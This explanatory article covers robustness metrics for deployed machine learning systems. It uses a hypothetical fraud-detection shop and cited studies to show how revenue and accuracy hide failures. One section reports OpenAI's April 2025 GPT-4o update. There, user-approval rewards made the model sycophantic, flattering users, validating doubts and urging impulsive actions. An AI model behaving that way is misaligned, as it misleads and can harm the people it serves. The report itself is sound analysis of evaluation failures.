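# Robustness metrics for deployed machine learning systems alongside business KPIs

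## What is measured when a machine learning system is in use

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples to estimate answers for new cases, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, how many coats a shop will sell in March, or which search result a user wants. Companies that use these models usually track how often the model is right and their own business results, such as revenue or the share of visitors who buy something. Both describe results under the conditions at the time. Robustness metrics describe how well performance holds up when conditions change because customers behave differently, a data feed breaks, or someone tries to fool the model.

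*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses "ML system" to mean the model and everything that makes it useful: the data sources, the code that turns raw data into the model's inputs, the servers, the application that uses the predictions, and the people who run the system and act on its output. The model is commonly a small part of the system, and much of the risk lies in the connections around it. For example, a fraud model that is as good as it was at release can still do badly if another team renames a field in the customer database.

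Before release, developers mostly examine the model on its own. They score it on a test set, which consists of past cases with known answers that they kept out of training. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues at IBM, 2020) describes such sets as expensive to maintain and notorious for going out of date, since live data keep changing. Live cases also arrive without the correct answers that a test set includes.

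### An ordinary month at an online shop

A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000,000 orders a month, each worth $100, and 5,000 of them are fraudulent. A model scores every order as it comes in, and the shop's software approves or blocks it. The model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the good orders.

| Orders in a month | Approved | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
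| Good | 990,025 | 4,975 | 995,000 |
| Total | 990,525 | 9,475 | 1,000,000 |

The shop records every approved order as revenue immediately. If an order was fraudulent, the card company reclaims the money 60 days later (a chargeback). The month's recorded revenue is $99,052,500, which includes $50,000 from the 500 missed frauds that the shop will have to return. The 4,975 good orders that the model blocked would have brought in another $497,500. Measured by revenue, blocking good orders costs the shop about ten times as much as missing fraud. The gap in profit is smaller, because the shop loses the goods in a fraud but only the margin on a blocked sale. The system performed as its builders expected this month.

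### Business figures, accuracy and robustness

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a figure a business uses to judge its results. Arnold and colleagues list sales rate, click rate, customer satisfaction and time on page. They argue that KPIs are ultimately what matter, because customers deal with an application and may not know that it contains a model. A team that ignores KPIs can waste effort improving a model score that affects no one outside the team. The shop's KPIs might be its revenue, the share of orders it approves (99.05%) and the money it loses to chargebacks.

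Accuracy measures compare the model's output with the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases that the model got right. Here the model caught 4,500 frauds and approved 990,025 good orders out of a million, so its accuracy is 99.45%. The shop would score slightly higher with no model, since approving every order would be right 99.5% of the time. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, write that accuracy gives no reasonable estimate of a model's quality where one class of cases is rare, and they prefer a score that combines precision and recall.

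Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of blocked orders that were fraudulent. Here it is 4,500 of 9,475, or 47%, so more than half of the orders the shop turns away are legitimate. Specificity is the share of good orders that get through, 99.5%. Which measure matters most depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that picks out safe videos for children, which needs high precision because leaving out some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. Recall matters more in a system that detects shoplifters, because staff may put up with false alarms if they catch most of the thieves.

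Measuring robustness means running the system on ordinary cases, running it again under altered or hostile conditions (a stress test), and comparing the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. It divides the success rate under faults or altered inputs by the success rate in the ordinary run, and caps the result at 1. If the shop's model had a recall of 90% on ordinary orders and 81% on altered ones, its robustness ratio would be 0.9. The revenue report and the accuracy figure would reflect that drop only if the altered conditions had already occurred. The ratio does not measure the level of performance, so a model that catches half of all fraud under both sets of conditions scores 1.

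The literature on live systems tends to cover measures that are easy to collect. Naveed and colleagues found that their sources most often covered operational performance (speed, errors, cost), changes in the model's inputs, safety, and changes in its outputs. Fewer sources covered effects on the business, and only two covered changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers. These counts are weak evidence of what companies do in practice, because they reflect what researchers write about and what vendors offer. Of the 94 sources, 39 are websites of monitoring tools.

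### Robustness, resilience and reliability

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs, surroundings or opponents differ from those its builders prepared it for. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that different communities' understandings of the word overlap only a little. A report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which Bayram and Ahmed quote, asks a system to maintain its performance "under any condition", which no real system could do. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from a framework that the US standards agency is revising, uses the milder phrase "under a variety of circumstances" and adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings.

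Tamponi and colleagues object that abstract definitions like these do not tell a company what to test. They split the question into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes it has to withstand. They let the tolerated loss in performance depend on the risk. The shop could check a specific statement such as "recall stays above 85% when a quarter of the orders come from a country missing from the training data", but "the model is robust" is too vague to check.

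Resilience is robustness plus the ability to notice a failure, limit its damage and recover. *Resilience* (2026), which deals with social and economic systems, likewise requires both withstanding a shock and recovering from it. Fault tolerance, an older engineering term, means keeping a service running through specified component failures. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), on AI that runs on scattered devices, contrasts fault tolerance, which applies fixed remedies to known failures, with resilience, where a system may temporarily lose some performance but recovers and adapts to cope better next time. Bayram and Ahmed instead use robustness for handling difficult data, including noisy and hostile data, and resilience for recovering from disruptions such as hardware failures and software bugs. By their definitions, a model that misses a new kind of fraud has a robustness problem, however long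 it lasts. The wider definition of resilience also takes into account the time until somebody notices and repairs the problem.

Reliability is the widest of these terms. Rabanser and colleagues, who took their scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other fields with strict safety rules, divide it into four parts:

- consistency: the system does the same thing when it meets the same case again;
- robustness: its performance declines gradually under strain, without a sudden collapse;
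- predictability: its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong;
- safety: its failures do limited harm.

NIST uses an engineering definition of reliability: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions". A system can meet that definition and still be fragile when those conditions change, so NIST treats robustness as a separate quality.

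The difference with the largest practical consequences is whether robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks. Bayram and Ahmed count resistance to hostile data as robustness, while Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires both robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. It lists inputs designed to mislead a model under cybersecurity, but uses the word "resilient" for both faults and attacks. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read both requirements as a demand for resilience against disruptions of performance. Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, and the European standard on accuracy and robustness, which the German standards institute DIN lists under its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is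 still a draft. A buyer who is told that a product has passed its robustness tests therefore has to ask whether those tests included attacks.

### Changed data, faults and attacks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained a model and the data it now meets; drift is such a shift developing over time. Let X stand for what the model sees of an order and Y for whether the order is fraudulent. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

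P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies distribution shifts by which part of the data distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, when a shop that uses a model to score the risk of its orders opens in a new country, the mix of orders changes, but an order with given features is as risky as before. The model may still perform worse because its training data contained few orders like the new ones.

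In label shift, the class shares P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose that fraudulent orders double to 10,000 in a month of a million orders, and the model still catches 90% of them and blocks 0.5% of good orders. Missed frauds double to 1,000. Precision rises from 47% to about 65% and accuracy falls by about 0.05 of a percentage point, yet the model distinguishes good orders from bad ones as well as before. Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that such changes can set off false alarms in monitoring software. Recall and specificity do not change, because each is calculated from one class only.

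Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and answer. For example, an express order to a new address used to be a gift but is now usually fraudulent. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what the model estimates. Real shifts are seldom purely of one type. Label shift also alters P(Y|X), because by Bayes' rule, doubling the share of fraud roughly doubles the odds of fraud for every order, regardless of its features.

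Faults in data or software can do the same damage even when the world has not changed. Records may arrive incomplete or out of date, or the live system may calculate an input differently from the training code. Rabanser and colleagues test their agents with timeouts, malformed responses, reordered fields and changed date formats. An ordinary program often stops with an error when it receives invalid input, but a model that receives a wrong account age may return a score that looks like any other. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures, in which the system stays available and its responses remain technically valid but decline in quality.

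The remaining source of trouble is deliberate attack. Article 15 of the AI Act lists several forms. An attacker may tamper with the training data (data poisoning) or with ready-made components used in training (model poisoning). Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks are attempts to obtain information that should stay secret. In the shop, a fraudster might adjust the size and timing of orders until they pass. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) points out that attack and distribution shift overlap, since a shift may come from the surroundings or an attacker may cause it deliberately. A change in the data does not by itself show which has happened.

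### Correct answers that come late or never

Every accuracy measure depends on ground truth, which in live use is often unavailable when a company wants it. The shop learns of a missed fraud after 60 days, so its count of June's missed frauds is not complete until the end of August. Card issuers can learn sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operators of a real detection system had blocked only 1% of affected cards within an hour of the first fraud on each card, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

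When the shop blocks an order, no chargeback can follow, so it does not find out whether the customer was honest unless it investigates. In an invented example, the number of wrongly blocked orders can be set at 4,975, but a real shop would have to estimate that number, and its precision with it. Prati and de Faria describe the same problem in lending and medical screening, where the outcome becomes known only for the people whom the model let through. A score based on those cases alone can be biased. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts and that some customers rarely read their card statements, so some frauds stay in the records as good payments.

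Prati and de Faria cite an earlier survey that sorts live data by whether ground truth arrives immediately or late, and for all cases or only some. The least explored combination was late and partial ground truth, which is the shop's situation. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources reported missing ground truth as an obstacle and eight offered a way to deal with it, mostly by monitoring substitute signals. The shop counts missed frauds as sales until the chargebacks come in, so even in ordinary times its recorded revenue includes two months of them, about 1,000 orders and $100,000.

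## Why revenue and accuracy can look healthy while a system fails

The shop counts a missed fraud as a sale until the chargeback comes, so a model that misses more fraud raises the shop's recorded revenue. Suppose a new type of fraud appears and makes up 500 of the month's 5,000 frauds. The model still catches 90% of the familiar types but only 20% of the new one. It misses 450 familiar frauds and 400 new ones, for a total of 850, up from 500. If the new type later grows to 60% of all fraud, the model misses 2,600.

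| | Ordinary month | New type is 10% of fraud | New type is 60% of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed frauds | 500 | 850 | 2,600 |
| Recall | 90% | 83% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 99.45% | 99.42% | 99.24% |
| Recorded revenue | $99,052,500 | $99,087,500 | $99,262,500 |
| Chargebacks 60 days later | $50,000 | $85,000 | $260,000 |

When the new type of fraud first appears, accuracy falls by 0.035 of a percentage point and recorded revenue rises by $35,000. Subtracting chargebacks does not reveal the problem either. Revenue is then $99,002,500 in all three columns, because the shop pays back exactly what it took for the missed frauds. The thieves keep the goods, and that loss appears in the shop's costs.

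### Averages hide small slices

A slice is a defined part of the traffic, such as one region, one customer group or one type of fraud. An overall score is an average of the scores in the slices, weighted by their size. For recall, let w be a slice's share of all frauds and r the recall within it:

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In the shop this gives an overall recall of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%. Recall is 70 points lower on the new type of fraud than on the others, but the new type is only a tenth of all fraud, so it lowers overall recall by 7 points. Accuracy also counts the good orders, so the 500 frauds of the new type have a weight of only 0.0005 and the gap lowers accuracy by 0.035 of a point. A model that missed every fraud and wrongly blocked the usual number of good orders would still be 99.0% accurate.

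A small improvement elsewhere can cancel the loss. If the share of good orders that the model wrongly blocks fell from 0.50% to 0.46% in the same month, accuracy would go up. Naveed and colleagues describe a similar pattern in recommendation, where offline accuracy can hold steady while one protected group gets worse results. In the literature they reviewed, checks on individual slices get less attention than fixed thresholds and comparisons of whole distributions.

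Checking every slice is hard because 50 countries, 10 payment methods and 20 product groups make 10,000 combinations, and the shop has only 5,000 frauds a month. Most combinations would contain no fraud in a given month. The new type of fraud may also occur across all of these categories, and the shop cannot track it as a slice until an investigator has recognised it and worked out how to describe it.

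### Outcomes arrive late

The shop receives no chargebacks from the new fraud for 60 days. If its monthly report counts every approved order without a chargeback as correct, the model's month-end recall will appear to be 100%, whether the model missed 500 frauds or 2,600. If 400 frauds of the new type get through each month, about 800 will get through before the first chargeback arrives.

After that, chargebacks rise from about 17 a day to 28, a jump too large to be chance if it lasts a week. A shop that watches its chargebacks will therefore notice the problem about two months after it began, but it may never notice from revenue alone.

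In other systems, the correct answer takes longer to arrive. *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Motohashi, 2019) reproduces an example from the travel site Booking.com, where a model predicts while a customer is still shopping whether they will write a review after their stay. The correct answer comes only after the stay, which can be months away. The company's researchers consider precision and recall inappropriate in such cases.

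Ground truth is sometimes missing because somebody has already corrected the model's mistake, which is one of the reasons Naveed and colleagues list. If the shop's staff phone customers about odd-looking orders and cancel the fraudulent ones before dispatch, those orders produce no chargebacks. This prevents the loss, but unless the staff record why they cancelled, the data won't show the model's errors.

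### Seasons, prices and campaigns move the same figures

The extra $35,000 in the first bad month is tiny compared with normal changes in revenue. July has one more day than June, which is worth about $3.3 million to the shop. Even if nothing changed and customers ordered independently of one another, chance would typically shift the monthly count by about 1,000 orders (the square root of a million), or $100,000. A price change or a holiday campaign would change revenue much more.

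Ten of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report difficulty linking a model's behaviour to business results, partly because of seasonal effects and the company's own interventions. Only three offer help, mostly dashboards that put technical measures next to revenue. These dashboards can show that a technical measure and revenue moved together, but not whether the model or the market caused the change.

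Arnold and colleagues suggest storing KPIs and model measures under a common identifier, so that a team can trace a bad business result to the predictions behind it. They also propose an alert for when a KPI or the model's estimated accuracy drops. Once chargebacks come in, the shop's staff could use the identifier to look up the score the model gave each fraudulent order. An alert on falling revenue would not go off, because revenue goes up.

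An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares the results. Both groups shop in the same season and see the same campaigns, so a difference between them comes from the versions or from chance. But the comparison doesn't reveal a weakness that both versions share. If the old and new fraud models each catch 20% of a new type of fraud, the test shows no difference between them on it.

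### Conditions that have not occurred, or occur rarely

The model was weak against the new fraud before any appeared, and would have caught only 20% of it. This weakness had no effect on recall, accuracy or revenue because no orders yet involved that kind of fraud. A test set of past orders would not reveal it either, for the same reason. After several years without this fraud, the shop would have a long record of good results under familiar conditions, but no information about how the model handles it.

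Some conditions do occur, but so seldom that a sample is likely to miss them. Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This formula, often called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

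Suppose the shop investigates 1,000 randomly chosen approved orders each month. In an ordinary month, about 0.05% of approved orders are fraudulent, and the sample has a 60% chance of containing no fraud. In the month with 850 missed frauds, that chance is still 42%, so a clean sample hardly helps to tell the two months apart. After 1,000 clean orders, the upper bound on the fraud rate is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed frauds a month, which does not rule out even the 2,600 in the last column of the table.

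The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the company cares about, so thirty thousand orders from June do not bound the failure rate in December. The rule also does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one order that passes will repeat it. A failure that is rare among ordinary customers can then become common within days.

### The system can influence its own score

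A shop's fraud model partly determines the data the shop uses to judge it. If the model blocks every order from one country, the shop will receive no chargebacks from there, and a chargeback report will make the policy look successful no matter how many honest customers it turned away.

The problem is common when a company trains a model on a substitute for what it wants because the substitute is quicker to measure. Travel companies want bookings, for example, but clicks are far more numerous. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system that chooses which photos a travel marketplace shows. Its developers trained a model on five weeks of engagement data from the home page, then used it on the search page to pick the highest-scoring photo for each listing. They concluded that more engagement at one step does not necessarily bring more bookings. A version that considered only photos suited to the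 guest's search did better, and the developers estimated that the improvement on search brought in millions of dollars in additional revenue.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

User approval similarly misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how this version passed its review.

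OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely when a set of reward signals rates them highly. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when developers tested them separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and publishes no measurements to support it.

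Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared datasets, to test personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the launch evaluations measured it.

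OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable figures against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

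This was a behavioural failure that user approval did not reveal. OpenAI traced it to changes in the model and described no change in the users or their questions, so it was not a failure under distribution shift. A robustness ratio would not have exposed it either, because a model that flatters people equally under ordinary and altered conditions can score 1. As in the shop example, the signal was misleading. Thumbs-up ratings were both a training reward and a measure in the A/B test, so the test partly measured what the training had encouraged.

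OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to stopping a launch over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' judgements and the A/B results look good.

### Do better model scores bring better business results?

In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Booking.com researchers Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) looked at 23 pairs of models. In each pair, one model had already proved its value in a randomised trial and the other was a possible replacement. Motohashi shows from the paper that, for each pair, the researchers recorded the relative change in the model's offline score and the relative change in a business measure, such as conversion, in a new randomised trial.

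The offline score for classifiers was ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For models that sort items into a list, it was mean reciprocal rank, which is higher the nearer the first correct item is to the top. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the study, gives the correlation between gains in score and gains in business value as −0.1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one.

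With only 23 pairs, this estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 90% confidence interval from about −0.44 to +0.26, so the data are compatible with a weak positive link but hardly with a strong one. The result also concerns further improvements to models that already worked, and does not suggest that the models were useless. *150 successful machine learning models*, a blog post about the paper, notes that Booking.com's machine learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

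The researchers offered four possible explanations:

- The model may already have delivered nearly all the value that there was to gain.
- As models improve, the old and new versions disagree about fewer customers, so fewer customers can show a difference in a trial. In Motohashi's example, the old model is right 80% of the time and the new one corrects half of its errors but adds new errors in 5% of cases. The two then differ for only about 15% of customers.
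- Customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling.
- The model may have become too good at a substitute goal. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Customers clicked on them to compare, faced too many near-identical choices, and booked less.

The second explanation differs from the others in that a real improvement could exist but be too small for the trial to detect. A more accurate model could also lose bookings if it takes longer to answer. In another Booking.com experiment described in the same blog post, slowing the site's responses by about 30% reduced conversion by about 0.5%.

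However, a study from Amazon found that the best offline metrics usually predicted which product-ranking model would lead to more purchases. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. For each pair, they mixed both models' results into one list, showed it to customers, and counted the units bought from each model's results. One model was significantly better in 101 pairs, and the best offline metrics favored the same model in 97% of those pairs (95% confidence interval: 92% to 99%).

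The successful offline scores counted actual purchases, the same behaviour as the business measure, and used customers' searches from shortly before. Scores based on estimated purchase probabilities picked the winner in only 66% to 78% of the 101 pairs. Wang and colleagues also tested only which model was better, while the Booking.com researchers tested whether a larger gain in score brought a larger gain in value. This suggests that an offline score is a good guide to a KPI when it measures nearly the same thing under nearly the same conditions.

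Findings on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, are also mixed. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) found that in most studies that tested models both offline and with users, the most accurate model offline was not the most successful in use. It concluded that each business has to check for itself whether offline accuracy predicts success. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which used simulated environments, found that offline scores did predict performance, but that each further gain in score improved performance less. That fits the Booking.com explanation that mature models have little value left to add.

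The Booking.com study is also seven years old. The company's platform ran about 150 models at the time and more than 480 by 2024, according to InfoQ (2026). More importantly for the shop, Booking.com and Amazon both compared scores and sales under ordinary conditions and did not test robustness. Their results are evidence about whether a more accurate model earns more, but not about what a company gains from a model that holds up better when conditions change.

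### The case for judging models by business value first

If a better score does not reliably bring better results, a company could judge its models by money from the start, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* recommends. Precision, recall and similar measures compare a model with a baseline such as guessing, but do not show what the model is worth. Managers who cannot see the value have to approve a project on faith or cancel it, and the article contends that most cancel. It cites a 2023 survey in which data scientists ranked business KPIs as most important but reported that technical measures were the most commonly used.

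The article's example is a bank with 100 million card transactions a year, of which 100,000 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs the bank $500 and a false alarm costs $100. Without a model, the bank approves every transaction, which is 99.9% accurate but loses $50 million a year. A model that is only 99.8% accurate cuts that loss by $16 million. Accuracy ranks the model below approving everything because it weights both kinds of error equally.

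Tracking the cost of errors would solve part of the shop's problem. If a missed fraud costs the shop five times as much as a wrongly blocked order, as in the bank's case, the total cost of errors rises by 23% when the new type of fraud first appears. When that type reaches 60% of fraud, the total is 2.4 times its ordinary level. Revenue rises in both months and accuracy barely changes, so a manager who tracked the cost of errors would be much more likely to notice the failure.

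The choice of business figure matters, though. *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (2020) describes a trial in which Booking.com offered a free benefit to one group of customers and nothing to another. The offer clearly increased bookings, but its return on investment was negative. A team with bookings as its KPI would have continued the promotion and lost money. The costs of errors are also estimates. A reader of the MIT Sloan Management Review article asked how a bank could establish the $100 and $500 costs accurately, and Eric Siegel, who wrote it, replied that a reasonable estimate is much better than the usual practice of having none.

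Calculating the cost of errors does not help the shop detect them sooner. The calculation requires the number of missed frauds, which is still 60 days late, and the number of wrongly blocked customers, most of whom the shop will never identify. If a small sample contains no fraud, the estimated cost of missed frauds is zero, with the same wide margin of uncertainty as before.

Like accuracy, business value depends on conditions. The bank's $16 million is the saving in a year with that amount and mix of fraud. To estimate what its own model would be worth if a new type of fraud spread, the shop would need to know how likely that is and how much of the new fraud the model would catch. The shop cannot get the second figure from last year's sales. It could have estimated that figure before the fraud appeared only by running the model on orders unlike past ones.

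## Measuring performance under changed data and faults

Before the new type of fraud appeared, the shop could have run a stress test that treated a known type as new. It would have left every example of that type out of the training data, trained the model on the rest, and counted how many of the omitted frauds the model caught.

### Running a stress test

The shop first writes down the change it will test, the measure it will use and the loss it will tolerate. Here the change is a fraud type missing from the training data, the measure is recall, and the shop might require recall to stay above 50%. It should set that limit before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick one that the model meets. It can find conditions to test by looking at past incidents, plans such as opening in a new country, and the inputs the model relies on most.

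Next, the shop collects the cases. Suppose its records contain 400 confirmed account takeovers, in which a thief orders through a real customer's account. The shop removes them from the training data and from anything else that could pass on information about them, such as the tuning data and a blocklist its investigators compiled from those cases.

The baseline run uses 4,000 frauds of other types, which the shop also kept out of training. The model catches 3,600 of them, a recall of 90%. The same model catches 80 of the 400 account takeovers, or 20%, so the robustness ratio is 20 / 90 = 0.22. The threshold for blocking an order has to be the same in both runs, because a stricter one would catch more fraud but also block more good orders.

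Account takeovers might be hard to detect. To check, the shop can train a second model with some takeovers included and test it on others. If the second model catches 88% of them, the first one failed because takeovers were unfamiliar. If it catches only 25%, the shop's data probably do not distinguish takeovers from honest orders, and more examples will not help much.

The result also needs a margin of error. For a measured recall p among n frauds, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

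p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 takeovers and a recall of 20%, the formula gives an interval of about 16% to 24%. The matching interval for the ratio is about 0.18 to 0.27. The formula assumes that the takeovers are independent. If 20 gangs committed all 400, the uncertainty is larger, and the shop should estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole gangs instead of single orders.

When the altered cases are modified copies of the baseline cases, the shop can compare each case with its original, which narrows the margin of error. Suppose it deletes the customer's account age from a quarter of the 4,000 test frauds. The model now misses 230 frauds that it caught before and catches 30 that it missed, so recall falls by 5 points to 85%. The margin of error on that loss is ±0.8 points, compared with ±1.4 points if the shop had used two separate sets of 4,000 frauds.

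Developers can spoil a stress test by adjusting the model until it passes, since the test cases then in effect become training data. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image models, avoided this by choosing models and thresholds using only ordinary data and running each saved version of a model on the shifted test sets only once. Comparisons between models also need one fixed procedure. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) re-tested 14 training methods on seven image datasets and found that most of the robustness gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent testing.

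### Synthetic corruption and naturally shifted data

The simplest way to get altered cases is to damage ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its test set, ImageNet-C, contains copies of the photographs altered by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity.

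Synthetic cases are easy to produce, and testers control how severe they are. The correct answer usually stays the same after the change, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. This is less certain for the shop's orders. Deleting a field from a record does not change whether the order was fraudulent, but if testers rewrite the amount, the address and the time, they get an order that nobody placed and that has no correct answer.

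A synthetic test can also go out of date. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image models now learn from web pictures that already include blur, noise and compression, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with the distortions. They built a replacement with six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and made it large enough (over 130,000 images) for a 3% difference between models to be statistically significant. Nine models trained on web data differed far more on LAION-C (a standard deviation of about 27%) than on older test sets (an average of 10%). Likewise, once the shop trains its model on account takeovers, testing on them no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar fraud.

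Naturally shifted data are real cases from another place, period or group. They include changes that nobody would think of simulating, but they are harder to find and label. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori et al. (2020) evaluated 204 image models under 213 test conditions to see whether synthetic tests can stand in for natural data. Robustness to synthetic corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

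Most of this research concerns images and text. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that tabular data (rows and columns, such as the shop's order records) has received comparatively little attention, although it is the most common kind in practice.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that learn general patterns from many tables and then classify rows in a new one. To test predictions of who votes in US elections, they gave the models data from regions outside the South and tested them on the South. They split the data by household poverty for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, and by the share of borrowers who repay for predicting loan repayment. The shop could copy the first design by leaving one country out of training and testing on it.

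The models generally did worse on the shifted data. ROC AUC, the ranking measure from the Booking.com study, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, although the paper also mentions a few marginal gains. The loan results are imprecise because the ordinary test set had only 278 cases. I roughly calculate that an AUC from so few cases has a margin of error of about ±0.06, as large as the largest drop in the study. Loza and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, but that does not reduce the error from having so few test cases.

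### Replayed crises and data faults

A company can also replay a crisis from its own past. The shop would take a model trained only on data from before, say, a sudden lockdown or a large theft of card numbers, and run it on the orders that followed. In a replay, the products people buy, their addresses, the share of fraud and the delivery delays all change together, as in a real crisis. The model must not use anything the shop learned later, including corrected records. However, companies have few crises to replay, and the next one may not resemble them.

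Zillow, an American property company, used price forecasts to buy and resell houses, and closed that business in 2021 after losing $569 million. In *A Brief Overview of AI Governance for Responsible Machine Learning Systems*, a position paper from the software company H2O.ai, Gill, Mathur and Conde (2022) write that the models kept forecasting as if the market were "hot" after conditions had changed. They are certain that better governance could have prevented the loss, but they judge from published accounts and with hindsight. Testing the models on data from an earlier fall in house prices could have shown how far the forecasts lagged behind the market, though not when the market would next turn.

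Data faults are easier to reproduce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists missing values, wrong formats, corrupted data and bugs in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs. The shop could delete the account age, replace it with last week's value, or send it in months instead of days. Testers should introduce the fault where the data enter the system, rather than immediately before the model, so that the test covers the checks and default values in between. These may catch the fault or make it worse. For example, if the software replaces a missing account age with 0, every affected customer looks new.

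Tests can also remove one input after another to see how quickly performance declines. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) reports the relative change

Δ = (performance with i inputs altered − ordinary performance) / ordinary performance

This is the robustness ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 0.94 is the same result as a loss of 6%.

### The robustness ratio

The ratio is easy to calculate and explain, and it is suitable for checking one system against a set tolerance. However, it can mislead a company that uses it to choose between models.

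| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ordinary conditions | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy under stress | 76% | 75% |
| Robustness ratio | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Model B has the better ratio of accuracy under stress to accuracy under normal conditions, but model A is more accurate in both cases. If all errors are equally harmful, A is the better choice however often the stress occurs. B's ratio is higher only because its accuracy under normal conditions is lower. A report should therefore give performance under both conditions next to the ratio.

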